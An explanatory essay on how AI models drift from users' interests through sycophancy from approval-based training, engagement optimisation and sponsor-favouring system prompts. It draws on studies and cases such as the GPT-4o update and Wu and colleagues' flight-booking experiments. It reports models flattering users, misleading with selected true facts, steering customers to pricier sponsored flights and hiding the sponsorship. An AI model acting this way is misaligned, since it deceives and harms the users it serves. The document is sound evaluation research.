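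No one had intended this. Sick people generally do cost more to treat, insurers already had the cost data, and the algorithm didn't use race as an input. But its objective still differed from its intended purpose of finding the people who most needed help. Better accuracy would not have fixed this, because the lower spending on Black patients was a real pattern in the data, and a more accurate prediction of costs would have reproduced it more closely.

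A larger test set would have reduced sampling noise but left the gap between cost and need unchanged. Obermeyer and colleagues found the gap because they had a separate measure of how ill the patients were. When they trained an experimental algorithm to predict health as well as cost, the disparity fell sharply.

The same thing could happen to the travel assistant that learned from ten years of bookings by commission-earning agents. Suppose its vendor tests it on the same agents' bookings from the next year and counts an answer as correct when it matches what the agent booked. The assistant gets a point each time it copies an agent's preference for an airline that pays commission. A version that always found the cheapest suitable flight would score lower. The vendor might choose the higher-scoring version and believe it was improving the product.

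### Misleading with true statements

So far each answer has been a single choice, which a scorer can mark right or wrong. A chat assistant usually adds several sentences of explanation, and a scorer can check each claim in them separately. Suppose the assistant tells the traveller that the 210-euro flight is nonstop, leaves at 7:40, usually arrives on time and will get her to Zurich before noon. All four claims are true, so the answer gets full marks, even though it never mentions the 140-euro flight.

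Selection can be just as misleading when the assistant discusses only one option. Suppose there are ten reviews of a hotel. Seven would be favourable if the hotel were good and four if it were poor, and the traveller begins by thinking the two equally likely. The assistant quotes three favourable reviews. If she assumes that it picked them at random, the odds that the hotel is good are multiplied by

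(7 × 6 × 5) / (4 × 3 × 2) = 8.75

and she becomes about 90 percent confident. But if the assistant always quotes three favourable reviews, it could have done so for either kind of hotel. The quotations then carry no information, and she should still be at 50 percent. A fact-checker would find all three quotations genuine.

The drug experiment suggests how an advertisement can affect this kind of selection. HealthDay reports that when models chose the advertised drug in free-text answers, they repeated 52.7 percent of the advertisement's claims, compared with 19.4 percent in their other answers. Even if all of those claims were accurate, the advantages of the three competing drugs were less likely to appear in the answer because the prompt contained no advertisements for them.

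Users can't always discover a chatbot's objective by asking it directly. One participant in Tang and colleagues' study asked the chatbot whether it was being paid to advertise, and it said no. The participant later complained that it had tried to mislead with "a technically true thing". The chatbot was following instructions to promote a product, but the researchers had only simulated the bidding between advertisers, so the denial may well have been literally true.

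The order of options can also mislead. An assistant makes no false statement when it lists the commission-paying flight first and the cheaper one fifth, but a traveller in a hurry may read only the first. In Allouah and colleagues' mock shop, changing only a product's position changed what the shopping models bought.

Comparing several sources gives people some protection against omissions, because one source may include what another leaves out. BMJ's *Invisible prescribers* (2025) argues that Google's AI summaries weaken this protection in medicine by replacing the comparison with one combined answer. The article is a commentary and doesn't measure the effect, but the concern is reasonable.

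Checking items one at a time can also make good advice look bad. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) tested which mental health treatments models recommend. For obsessive-compulsive disorder, models often mentioned two antipsychotic drugs that they also rated slightly negatively as a first treatment. A scorer who recorded only the drug names would call this inconsistent. But 291 of the 293 answers that mentioned the drugs attached a condition, such as adding one only when the first treatment had partly worked. The condition makes the recommendation sensible, and the same scorer would not notice if an assistant left it out.

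To catch omissions, a scorer needs to know what a complete answer would include. For the flight, that means at least the cheapest suitable fare. For a drug, it might mean the main alternatives, their prices and when a doctor would prefer them. If a vendor writes this list for its own assistant, it can exclude whatever the assistant tends to omit.

### What a good test can establish

None of this makes accuracy irrelevant to motives. If the answer key is right, every steered answer is a mistake, so an assistant with few mistakes can't have steered often. Let A be its overall score and c the share of conflict cases in the test. The steered answers cannot outnumber the mistakes, so

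steering rate ≤ (1 − A) / c

In the test with 2 percent conflict cases, a score of 90 percent limits the error rate in those cases to 0.1/0.02, or 500 percent, which rules out nothing. If half of the questions are conflict cases, the same score gives a limit of 20 percent. The traveller picks the worse flight 30 percent of the time by herself, so she would do better to follow this assistant even in conflict cases, whatever the vendor's intentions, provided that the test's conflict cases resembled her own bookings and that a mistake did about the same harm whoever made it.

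This is the best case for relying on accuracy, and it depends heavily on how the tester builds the test. The test needs many conflict cases of several kinds, because an assistant that recommends flights fairly may still hide a fee or push an unnecessary loan. Wu and colleagues, for example, built seven scenarios. The tester should also report the conflict cases separately, because the 20 percent limit in the example assumes that every mistake fell in a conflict case. A separate count would show how many did.

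Each case should appear in three versions that differ only in whether the commission is on the better flight, the worse flight or neither. This design distinguishes steering from carelessness. It also detects steering when the flights are almost equally good, as long as the tester records which one the assistant chose as well as whether the choice was acceptable. Omar and colleagues similarly recommend testing medical AI systems with and without promotional content.

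People with no stake in the result should write the answer key, which should identify the best option for the user, including its price. Where one mistake can do much more harm than another, the tester should report the loss in euros or in health as well as the number of errors. For longer answers, the key should also list the facts that would change a reasonable user's decision, so that leaving one out lowers the score.

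Test questions should resemble the ones users ask. In *Curbside Chatbots*, models recommended the two antipsychotics in more than 80 percent of answers when a clinician asked, but in 13 to 19 percent when a layperson asked. A test written by doctors in their own vocabulary could therefore be a poor measure of what patients are told.

The tester should also use the product that the public uses. Researchers often query models through an API, a direct connection for software, because it is convenient. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) argues that this is the wrong way to study product recommendations, since consumers seldom ask for them through APIs. It collected answers to 117 real shopping questions from both the consumer versions and the APIs of ChatGPT and Gemini. It also notes that repeating a question can produce different recommendations, so a tester has to ask each question several times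 to estimate how often the assistant steers.

Finally, the vendor should not see the questions in advance, or it could train the assistant to behave well on them. The tester also has to repeat the test when the vendor changes the model, its instructions or its advertisers. Even then, the result covers only the kinds of conflict the tester thought to include, which is one reason researchers also audit models for hidden objectives.

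Finding the conflict cases may be the hardest part for an outsider. Omar and colleagues knew which product stood to gain because they inserted the drug advertisements themselves. An independent tester can compare the travel vendor's recommended fares with the cheapest ones available, but unless the vendor reveals which airlines pay it commissions, and how much, the tester can't be sure which of the bad recommendations earned it money.

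## What happens when an assistant is trained for approval or engagement?

An assistant can have a divergent objective even if nobody pays its vendor a commission. Suppose the traveller plans to fly home from Zurich on the last flight of the day, which leaves soon after her meeting should end, and asks the assistant whether this is a good plan. The plan is poor because meetings run late, but an assistant that was rewarded in training for answers users like may call it excellent. This would still be a conflict case, even though no airline gains from it, because the answer would please her without helping her.

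*Sycophancy* means telling users what they want to hear even when it is inaccurate or against their interests. It can arise on any subject, and an outsider couldn't discover it from a contract or pricing page. Its main cause is probably how vendors use people's ratings in training.

### From ratings to sycophancy

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) outlines how developers usually train an assistant. They first train a language model on a very large body of text. They then collect human judgements of its answers and train a second model, called a preference model or reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. Finally, they adjust the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The way the trained assistant chooses its answers is called its *policy*.

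A common type of reward model gives each answer a score, r, and predicts people's choices from the difference between two scores:

Pr(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the scores are equal, the model predicts an even split. If A scores 0.4 more than B, it predicts that about 60 percent of raters will choose A.

A preference for agreement can come from the people who compare answers during training. Suppose that when two answers are equally accurate, raters choose the one that agrees with the user 60 percent of the time. The reward model will then add about 0.4 to an answer's score for agreeing. On an easy question, raters might choose the correct answer over an equally agreeable wrong one 80 percent of the time. Correctness then adds about 1.4, so a correct answer that contradicts the user still scores higher than a wrong one that agrees. But on a hard question, raters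 might choose the correct answer only 55 percent of the time. Correctness then adds about 0.2, and a wrong answer that agrees with the user scores about 0.2 higher than a correct one that contradicts her.

The final stage can turn this slight preference into a strong one. Developers usually reward the assistant for high scores but penalise it for moving too far from the original model. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

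(original probability) × e^(r/β)

If the original model was equally likely to give either answer to the hard question, then with β at 0.1 the trained assistant gives the wrong but agreeable answer almost 90 percent of the time, although only about 55 percent of raters would have preferred it. This can happen even if no rater wants flattery, as long as raters like agreement a little and can't check the facts.

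*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that models tended to conform to users' preferences and changed their answers when users disagreed. This summary of its findings comes from *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026).

According to Sharma and colleagues, developers now often add artificial training examples based on written principles for how the model should behave, although human feedback is still central. They also tested whether a modern preference model rewards answers that take over a user's judgement, such as a direct verdict on a moral question that she could have worked through herself. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out such answers and sampled 32 answers to each from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then used a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers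 to pick the best. Giving the preference model more answers to choose from made little difference to how often its pick took over the user's judgement.

So a carefully trained preference model need not make this problem worse, but this one didn't reduce it. The prompts were artificial, and the AI system that classified the answers sometimes gave near-identical ones different labels, so the test is only a rough guide to ordinary use.

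### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI's explanation fits the mechanism above. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, weakened "the influence of our primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in ...". In the worked example, this would be like raising the value of agreement from 0.4 to 0.8 without changing the value of correctness. OpenAI also admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that it had focused too much on short-term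 feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI asked testers to check the update's tone and style before release but did not explicitly ask them to check for sycophancy. Some testers said the model seemed slightly "off". OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well in A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups and compare the results. But those tests measured much the same thing as the new reward signal, namely whether people liked the answers. A model trained to win approval should do well on them whether or not its advice has improved.

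Outsiders can't easily check this account because they don't have OpenAI's training data. But it is fairly credible, since the company was explaining its own mistake and blamed a signal it still considers useful.

A user's experience with an assistant can therefore go out of date as quickly as an audit can. Willison (2025) notes that ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o had received five major updates since launch, all under the same name.

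### How often do assistants agree?

Estimates of sycophancy vary with the definition. Batista and Griffiths cite a 2025 study by Fanous and colleagues that found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2 percent of medical and mathematical cases. In 14.7 percent of cases, the model abandoned a correct answer for an incorrect one after the user disagreed. The lower figure matters more to a user who wants the right answer, because in those cases the model had already given it to her before she objected. Batista and Griffiths also cite Wang and colleagues, who found that when a user stated a wrong belief, models agreed with it 63.7 percent of the time on average, with rates from 46.6 to 95.1 percent across seven model families.

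Someone's opinion can be evidence, so changing an answer after hearing it is not always sycophantic. *BASIL* (2025) separates sycophancy from a response to evidence by comparing the probability a model gives a claim when a third party is said to believe it with the probability it gives when the user does. If the model gives 60 percent for the third party and 75 percent for the user, the odds double from 1.5 to 3, although only the source of the opinion has changed. *BASIL* measures such shifts as changes in log odds, here about 0.69.

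Most of these tests concern facts. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, by Myra Cheng and colleagues (final version in *Science*, March 2026), studied whether models approve of what users have done or plan to do. This matters for personal advice, where a model can flatter a user while contradicting her. If she writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies that she did what was right for her, it has disagreed with her statement but told her what she hoped to hear.

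On general advice questions, people's replies endorsed the asker's behaviour 39 percent of the time, and the 11 models that the researchers tested endorsed it much more often. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. They chose posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of them.

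That last figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, explains that the models had to give one of two verdicts. Choosing at random would therefore have sided with the poster half the time. To show a bias towards posters, one would also need posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the right, for the same reason that a test of the travel assistant needs flights without a commission. The comparison on general advice questions is better evidence, because people answered the same questions.

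The researchers ran these tests between March and August 2025, and vendors have since replaced many of the models. The figures show that sycophancy was common in widely used assistants at the time, but they are not a reliable estimate of its rate in current assistants.

### What flattering advice does to people

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments on people who receive sycophantic advice. In two, participants imagined being in one of four Reddit disputes in which the community had blamed the person asking, then read an AI-written reply that either took their side or agreed with the community. One of these experiments also varied how warm the reply sounded, and the other varied whether the researchers said it came from a person or an AI. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

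Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they were in the right and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising. The table shows the difference in ratings between those who received sycophantic replies and those who received critical ones.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varied warmth | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
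| Imagined dispute, varied source | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Some participants also wrote a letter to the other person in the dispute. About 75 percent of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read a sycophantic one. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which may partly explain the difference.

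Participants who received sycophantic replies rated their quality 9 to 15 percent higher and, in the warmth and live-chat experiments, said they were 13 percent more likely to return with similar questions. They also rated the system higher on "moral trust", a scale that covers truthfulness, integrity and goodwill, even though flattery should make people doubt those qualities.

Participants trusted the same reply less when the researchers attributed it to an AI system rather than a person, but it changed their judgement of the dispute about as much either way.

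The critical chatbot in the live experiment was instructed to treat the participant's behaviour as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The results therefore compare a flattering chatbot with a critical one, and some of the difference may be due to the critical one. Cheng and colleagues say they lacked a neutral comparison partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. The real conflicts were also deliberately ambiguous, and nobody established who had been in the right. The experiment therefore shows that a chatbot can change people's view of a conflict, but not that the change was for the worse.

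Ratings from everyday use show a similar preference. Sharma and colleagues, a team from Anthropic and outside institutions, used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for *disempowerment potential*, meaning that an exchange could leave users with false beliefs, with value judgements that were not their own, or acting against their own values. Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8 percent had moderate or severe potential of some kind. The most common way an exchange could distort a user's beliefs was by validating what the user already thought.

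The team then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential.

One reason may be that a rating can reflect only the harm a user has noticed by the time she gives it. In conversations with signs that harm had actually occurred, users who had sent messages Claude wrote for them and then regretted it, often because the words did not feel like their own, gave far fewer thumbs-up than average. But users who had adopted a false belief and acted on it, for example by confronting people they thought were conspiring against them, gave more thumbs-up than average, and most of them still held the belief. Training on such ratings would discourage advice that people quickly regret, but it could encourage advice that misleads them without their finding out.

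These ratings come from people who chose to give them, and each one covers a whole conversation. Sharma and colleagues also can't tell how the same users would have rated a better answer. Some users may simply want to hand over decisions, and the team accepts that this could explain part of the result.

### What agreement is worth

A user who knows that an assistant is sycophantic can still learn from it. Suppose the traveller is 60 percent sure that her plan is sound. The assistant says "you are right" 95 percent of the time when she is right and 60 percent of the time when she is wrong. If it agrees with her, the probability that she is right becomes

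(0.6 × 0.95) / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.6) ≈ 70 percent

If it disagrees, the probability falls to

(0.6 × 0.05) / (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.4) ≈ 16 percent

As with advice that goes against a vendor's interest, disagreement is the more informative answer. The table compares this assistant with two others.

| Assistant | Agrees when she is right | Agrees when she is wrong | Her confidence after it agrees | Her confidence after it disagrees |
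|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 95% | 60% | 70% | 16% |
| Impartial | 85% | 15% | 89% | 21% |
| Always agrees | 100% | 100% | 60% | Never happens |

The sycophantic assistant is still worth consulting. On 100 such questions, the traveller would be right 60 times if she relied on her own view. The assistant would disagree with her 19 times, correctly in 16 cases and wrongly in three. If she changed her mind in those 19 cases, she would be right 73 times. With the impartial assistant, she would be right 85 times.

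She may give the assistant's agreement too much weight. If she believed the assistant was right 95 percent of the time regardless of her own view, its agreement would raise her confidence to 97 percent instead of 70. She might then book a non-refundable ticket that she would not buy at 70.

Asking again doesn't help much. An assistant that agreed the first time because she seemed to want it to will probably agree again, so its repeated agreement should leave her confidence near 70 percent. If she treated three rounds of agreement as independent, her confidence would rise to 86 percent instead.

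The traveller can get more from the assistant by hiding her opinion. Batista and Griffiths give the example of a chatbot that is likely to say "yes" both to someone who asks whether films are getting longer and to someone who asks whether they are getting shorter. If the traveller describes her plan as a colleague's, or argues for the opposite plan in a separate conversation, the assistant has less to agree with. This takes some effort. Research that Batista and Griffiths cite found that people often search online with terms that fit what they already believe, such as "caffeine health risks", without noticing.

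### Can a rational user be misled?

The traveller could make these corrections because she knew how often the assistant agreed. Batista and Griffiths model a rational user who doesn't suspect the assistant of sycophancy. The assistant gives her evidence chosen as though her current guess were true, and she believes it is an ordinary sample of the facts.

Suppose a Friday flight is either unreliable, and late on 80 percent of Fridays, or reliable, and late on 20 percent. The traveller is 60 percent sure that it is unreliable. She tells the assistant her guess and asks for an example. In the model, people state a guess with a probability equal to their confidence in it, so she says "unreliable" 60 percent of the time and "reliable" 40 percent. An honest assistant would tell her what happened on a past Friday chosen at random. The sycophantic one picks a late Friday 80 percent of the time if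 she said "unreliable" and 20 percent if she said "reliable".

She will hear about a late flight with a probability of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 56 percent, and her confidence that the flight is unreliable will rise to 86 percent. If she hears about a punctual one, it will fall to 27 percent. The average is

0.56 × 86 + 0.44 × 27 ≈ 60 percent

which is where she started. This is true whether the flight is reliable or not. With an honest assistant, her average confidence would rise to 74 percent if the flight was unreliable and fall to 39 percent if it was reliable.

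Batista and Griffiths prove that this holds for any set of hypotheses:

E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

Here h is a hypothesis, d₀ is what the user knew at the start and d₁ is the evidence from the assistant. On average, the user's belief in each hypothesis doesn't change. Individual users still become more certain, because each new example favours one guess or the other and they count it as fresh evidence. If the conversation went on long enough, about 60 percent of people like the traveller would become sure that the flight was unreliable and the other 40 percent that it was reliable, whatever the truth.

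As with the hand-picked hotel reviews, the proof depends on the user's mistaken belief that the examples are a fair sample. If she knew how the assistant chose them, she would stay at 60 percent.

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea with 557 people, who tried to work out a hidden rule for sets of three numbers. Everyone first saw 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even, but many people guess something narrower, such as "numbers that go up by two". In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 gave them another set. The researchers varied how the chatbot chose the sets.

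| How the chatbot behaved | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gave random sets of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Gave sets that contradicted the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Gave sets that fitted the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Had no special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

(In a fifth group, the researchers told the chatbot to praise participants enthusiastically, and 11.8 percent found the rule.)

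The ordinary chatbot affected people much as the one that confirmed their guesses did. People who saw random sets found the rule five times as often as those with the ordinary chatbot, and most of those who didn't find it at least had reason to feel less sure. If participants had rated the chatbots by their own final confidence, they would probably have rated the most helpful one lowest.

The task was artificial and little was at stake. More participants in the random group than in the others dropped out before giving their final confidence rating, which may have affected that group's average rating. The experiment also doesn't show why the ordinary chatbot behaved as it did. It may have been flattering people, or it may have treated each guess as a request for a matching example.

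In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) ask whether warning users would be enough to prevent delusional spiraling. They were responding to reports about people like Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe during weeks of conversation with a chatbot.

They simulated conversations of 100 rounds about a claim that is either true or false, such as whether vaccines are safe. The user starts out 50 percent sure that the claim is true. In each round, she states an opinion, and the chatbot privately sees two pieces of evidence, each with a 60 percent chance of pointing towards the truth. With probability π, it reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion she just gave, even if it has to make something up. Otherwise, it picks one of the two pieces at random and reports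 it accurately. They ran 10,000 conversations for each value of π and counted how often the user became at least 99 percent sure of the false claim.

If the user assumes the chatbot is impartial, this almost never happens when π is 0 but happens in half of the conversations when π is 1. Even a π of 0.1 makes a detectable difference. Preventing the chatbot from making things up reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the chatbot can still choose whichever true item suits the user's opinion.

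Chandra and colleagues then simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic but not how often (π), which she has to estimate during the conversation. She is misled much less often, but still significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot when π is between 0.1 and 0.5. If the chatbot flatters her more than that, she tends to notice. A chatbot that can report only true items misleads her more often than one that invents evidence, probably because flattery is harder to detect when it relies on selected truths.

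Probability theory limits this remaining risk. If every value of π from 0 to 1 is equally likely, as the informed user assumes, she will become 99 percent sure of the false claim in at most one conversation in 99, on average across those values. Most of the danger in the model therefore comes from wrongly assuming that the chatbot is impartial, so the warning does far more good than the paper's title suggests. Chandra and colleagues reasonably argue that even a small increase matters at scale, since 0.1 percent of a billion users is a million people.

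These are simulations with chosen settings, and the simulated user has no other source of information. A real user can ask a friend or read a newspaper, so she should be safer than the simulated one. But real users also reason less well. Chandra and colleagues note that Torres came to suspect that his chatbot was flattering him but carried on anyway.

### Training for engagement

A vendor can also measure engagement without asking anyone for a rating, by tracking how many messages people send, how long they stay and how often they return. Lange warns that a developer may face a conflict of loyalty when engagement, retention or satisfaction figures shape how it trains an assistant.

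Training an assistant for return visits could make it sycophantic even if users never rated its responses. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people said they were more likely to return to the sycophantic system. If they did, a vendor that tested two versions and kept the one with more return visits would choose the sycophantic one. However, the experiments measured only intentions, and people often don't do what they say they will.

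Visits can also rise because an assistant is less useful. Suppose each visit to one assistant has a 90% chance of settling a user's question, each visit to another has a 50% chance, and users keep returning until they have an answer. The better assistant needs an average of about 1.1 visits per question and the worse one needs 2. If a user brings the better assistant ten questions a month but would bring the worse one only six, the better one gets about 11 visits and the worse one 12. A vendor that counted visits would choose the worse assistant, even though it answers four fewer questions per user each month.

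Even when people aren't frustrated, they may do things they wouldn't choose on reflection. Suppose the traveller opens the assistant at eleven at night to check a departure gate. It ends each reply by offering something else, such as restaurants near her hotel or a cheaper trip in May. Each offer seems worth another minute, and she goes to bed an hour later than she intended. Her messages show that she wanted each reply, but not that she wanted to spend an hour on the app. An assistant trained on message counts would learn to keep making these offers.

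Sharma and colleagues studied real conversations and found that some highly dependent users kept coming back to Claude after saying that they meant to act independently. These users exchanged between 40 and more than 300 messages in a conversation and asked things like whether to shower or eat first. Such cases were rare, and the study doesn't suggest that Anthropic trained Claude to cause them. But anyone who judged Claude by usage alone would count these people among its most satisfied users.

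An assistant can also increase engagement by changing what people want. Lange cites research arguing that systems trained to maximise engagement have an incentive to shift users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. The traveller might gradually come to enjoy browsing for holidays she will never take. She would then get what she wants each evening, though she might not have chosen to want it.

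### Are returning users well served?

A defender of engagement figures can reply that people usually return to things that help them, as patients go back to good doctors and readers renew subscriptions to good newspapers. On this view, a vendor that ignored return visits would discard some of its best evidence about quality, and critics who think they know better than millions of users should have to prove it.

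For many uses, return visits are good evidence that an assistant serves its user well. A programmer who returns every day because the assistant's code works can check that by running it. Return visits are much weaker evidence when the assistant gives personal advice, because the user may never find out whether it was right.

Asking people again later is the simplest way to test which explanation fits a particular product. The traveller could rate the advice about her last flight home once she has either caught it or missed it. In Sharma and colleagues' data, users who had already regretted sending a message gave much lower ratings than average, so a delay may change what ratings measure.

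Researchers can also measure results without relying on what users think of them. Batista and Griffiths, for example, checked whether participants had found the rule and also measured how confident they felt. For the travel assistant, researchers could check the fare paid and whether the traveller reached her meeting.

A third approach is to let people choose in advance. A vendor could give users a month with an assistant that keeps suggesting new topics and a month with one that stops when it has answered the question, then ask which they want for the following month. If people spend more time with the first but choose the second, time spent was a poor measure of their preferences. The order should vary between users so that novelty doesn't bias the result.

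Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of the psychological effects of regular conversations with AI, neither of which found clear long-term benefits for wellbeing. This doesn't show harm, and people may use an assistant for reasons other than their wellbeing. But it is a reason not to treat daily conversation with an assistant as proof that it benefits people.

Developers say they aim for more than approval. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says ChatGPT is meant to help people explore ideas, make decisions or envision possibilities, and promises changes to training and instructions to steer the model away from sycophancy. Anthropic trains preference models to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. These are stated intentions, and the April GPT-4o update shows how a training signal can work against them. OpenAI's explanation of that update concerns ratings and is not evidence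 that the company trained the model to keep people talking. Helping people make decisions is a reasonable goal, but users usually press the thumbs-up button before they have acted on the advice, so their ratings don't reflect how it worked out.

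## What happens when an assistant also earns money for its vendor?

A company that takes money from advertisers or sellers has a reason to steer its assistant's users deliberately, whereas one that trains its assistant on ratings may steer them unintentionally. A well-documented case of deliberate steering involves medical software that predates today's chat assistants.

### A paid alert in medical software

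Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, made software that doctors used to keep patient records. For years it gave the software away and earned money from advertising. The software also showed clinical decision support alerts, which are prompts that appear while a doctor is working on a patient's record, usually to remind the doctor of something useful, such as an overdue test.

In January 2020, the US Justice Department announced that Practice Fusion would pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil investigations. The company admitted that it had asked for and received kickbacks from a large opioid maker in return for using its software to influence what doctors prescribed. The opioid maker paid nearly $1 million for an alert that displayed questions about the patient's pain, then a menu of treatments that included opioids. The alert was meant to increase prescriptions of extended-release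 opioids.

In the wider civil case, the government alleged that Practice Fusion had let drug companies help choose the guidelines behind its alerts, set the conditions that triggered them and sometimes draft their wording. It also alleged that some alerts did not reflect accepted medical standards. The company settled these claims without a trial.

A doctor would have had trouble noticing the influence. Asking about pain is good practice and an opioid is sometimes the right treatment, so nothing on the screen had to be false. She had probably seen many alerts that were simply helpful, and she didn't know who had paid for this one.

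Practice Fusion sold influence over its advice in a field where that advice could seriously harm people, but one case doesn't show how often vendors do this. The company had to design a separate rule for each alert, whereas a company that deploys a language model can give the model one sentence of instructions that applies to every conversation.

### Models told to favour a sponsor

Wu and colleagues tested how models respond to such a sentence in three experiments that together cover their seven scenarios. In the first, each model works as the assistant on a flight booking site. Its *system prompt*, the standing instructions a company gives a model before any user writes to it, lists three sponsoring airlines. In one version, the researchers ask the model to prioritise showing these airlines' flights. In another, they ask it to guide customers towards buying them, and in a third, they say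 that company guidelines recommend favouring them. No version includes an instruction to hide anything or to disregard the customer.

A customer then asks to fly from New York to Mumbai that day. The model has to suggest one of two flights with similar schedules. The sponsored flight costs between $1,200 and $1,500, and the other costs between $500 and $699.

In the April 2026 version of the paper, the share of sponsored recommendations ranged from 28 percent for Claude 4.5 Opus to 83 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast. These figures are averages across customer types and across trials with and without reasoning before the answer. Lack of ability can't explain these rates, because the models only had to notice which of two prices was lower. The three versions of the system prompt produced no statistically significant difference, so the result doesn't depend on the wording of a single prompt.

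More advanced models were not reliably more loyal to the customer. Larger Claude and Gemini models treated customers much better than smaller ones did, but larger Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama models treated them worse.

Wu and colleagues also tried adding an instruction to act only in the customer's best interests. This helped with many models, but often only partly. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended the sponsored flight more often after most added instructions, even those that favoured the customer, and in many cases did so over 90 percent of the time. Without extended reasoning, Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the sponsored flight less often even when the added instruction favoured the company. So even if a vendor published its system prompt, someone would still have to test the assistant to find out how it behaves.

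### Richer and poorer customers

The system also received a short description of the customer, such as a neurosurgeon at a teaching hospital or a warehouse worker with long hours. According to *Just Ask for a Table*, a replication by Andreas Maier and colleagues, the original models recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1 percent of the better-off customers and 48.6 percent of the others.

Differences in urgency may explain part of that gap. The better-off customers wanted to attend a concert or see friends, while the others had urgent problems, such as a relative whose care had fallen through. A model might have treated the second group more gently for that reason.

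A further test varied wealth and commission directly. Wu and colleagues gave models the customer's total funds and told them that the site would earn 1, 10 or 20 percent of the price of a sponsored ticket. They then fitted this equation to each model's choices:

log odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β(c_n − c_s)/w + γrc_s

Here c_s is the price of the sponsored flight, c_n the price of the other one, w the customer's wealth and r the commission rate. The constant α measures how strongly the model favours the sponsored flight to begin with. A high β means the model favours it less when the extra cost is large compared with the customer's wealth, and a high γ means the model favours it more when the site earns more.

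For most models, α was moderate to high and β was positive, while γ was less consistent. Maier and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the test with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. At a 1 percent commission, it recommended the sponsored flight to 15 percent of customers with $500 and 93 percent of those with $200,000. At a 20 percent commission, the figures were 10 and 90 percent, respectively.

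The model followed the instruction to favour sponsors rather than carefully pursuing the site's revenue, and how far it went depended mostly on what the customer could pay. An assistant could therefore steer customers heavily toward a vendor's sponsors even if it barely responds to how much the vendor earns.

The models' restraint towards poorer customers is not clearly benevolent either. When a customer could afford only the cheaper ticket, models recommended the more expensive, sponsored one 21.4 percent of the time on average. Wu and colleagues report that models held back after inferring that the customer was unlikely to buy a flight she couldn't afford, and a good salesperson would reason the same way. When the customer could afford neither ticket, the average rose to 31.5 percent, even though the sponsored flight would put her further into debt.

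Reasoning before answering reduced sponsored recommendations to poorer customers by 9 percentage points on average, with a margin of error of 10.5 points, so the true effect could be zero. It increased sponsored recommendations to better-off customers by 17.5 points. A traveller who mentions that she is a surgeon may therefore be more likely to get a sponsored recommendation, particularly if the assistant reasons before answering.

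### What models leave unsaid

In the second experiment, a customer asks to book a particular flight that isn't sponsored, and the model has information about a sponsored alternative that costs about twice as much. Wu and colleagues recorded whether the model mentioned the alternative and, if so, how it described it. A second language model classified the answers.

The table gives results for four models that reasoned before answering poorer customers. The last two columns cover only answers that mentioned the sponsored flight.

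| Model | Mentioned the sponsored flight | Described it more favourably | Did not say it was sponsored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 93% | 38% |
| GPT-5.1 | 94% | 18% | 84% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66% | 3% | 74% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 56% | 0% | 100% |

(The April paper is inconsistent about the last model. Its text gives 28 percent where its table of results gives 56.)

Suggesting the sponsored flight is hard to defend as a service to the customer because it was so much more expensive, though someone who has chosen too quickly may be glad to hear of an alternative. Grok also described the sponsored flight more favourably in nearly all of its answers. The sponsors were random, so a fair adviser would have had no reason to do this in more than half of them.

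Wu and colleagues found no false statement about either flight in any answer. When the models mentioned the sponsored flight, they left out the price in only 21 percent of answers, mostly because of weaker models. But on average they left out the sponsorship 65 percent of the time. A fact-checker would have passed these answers, but the customer would not have known why the assistant mentioned a second flight.

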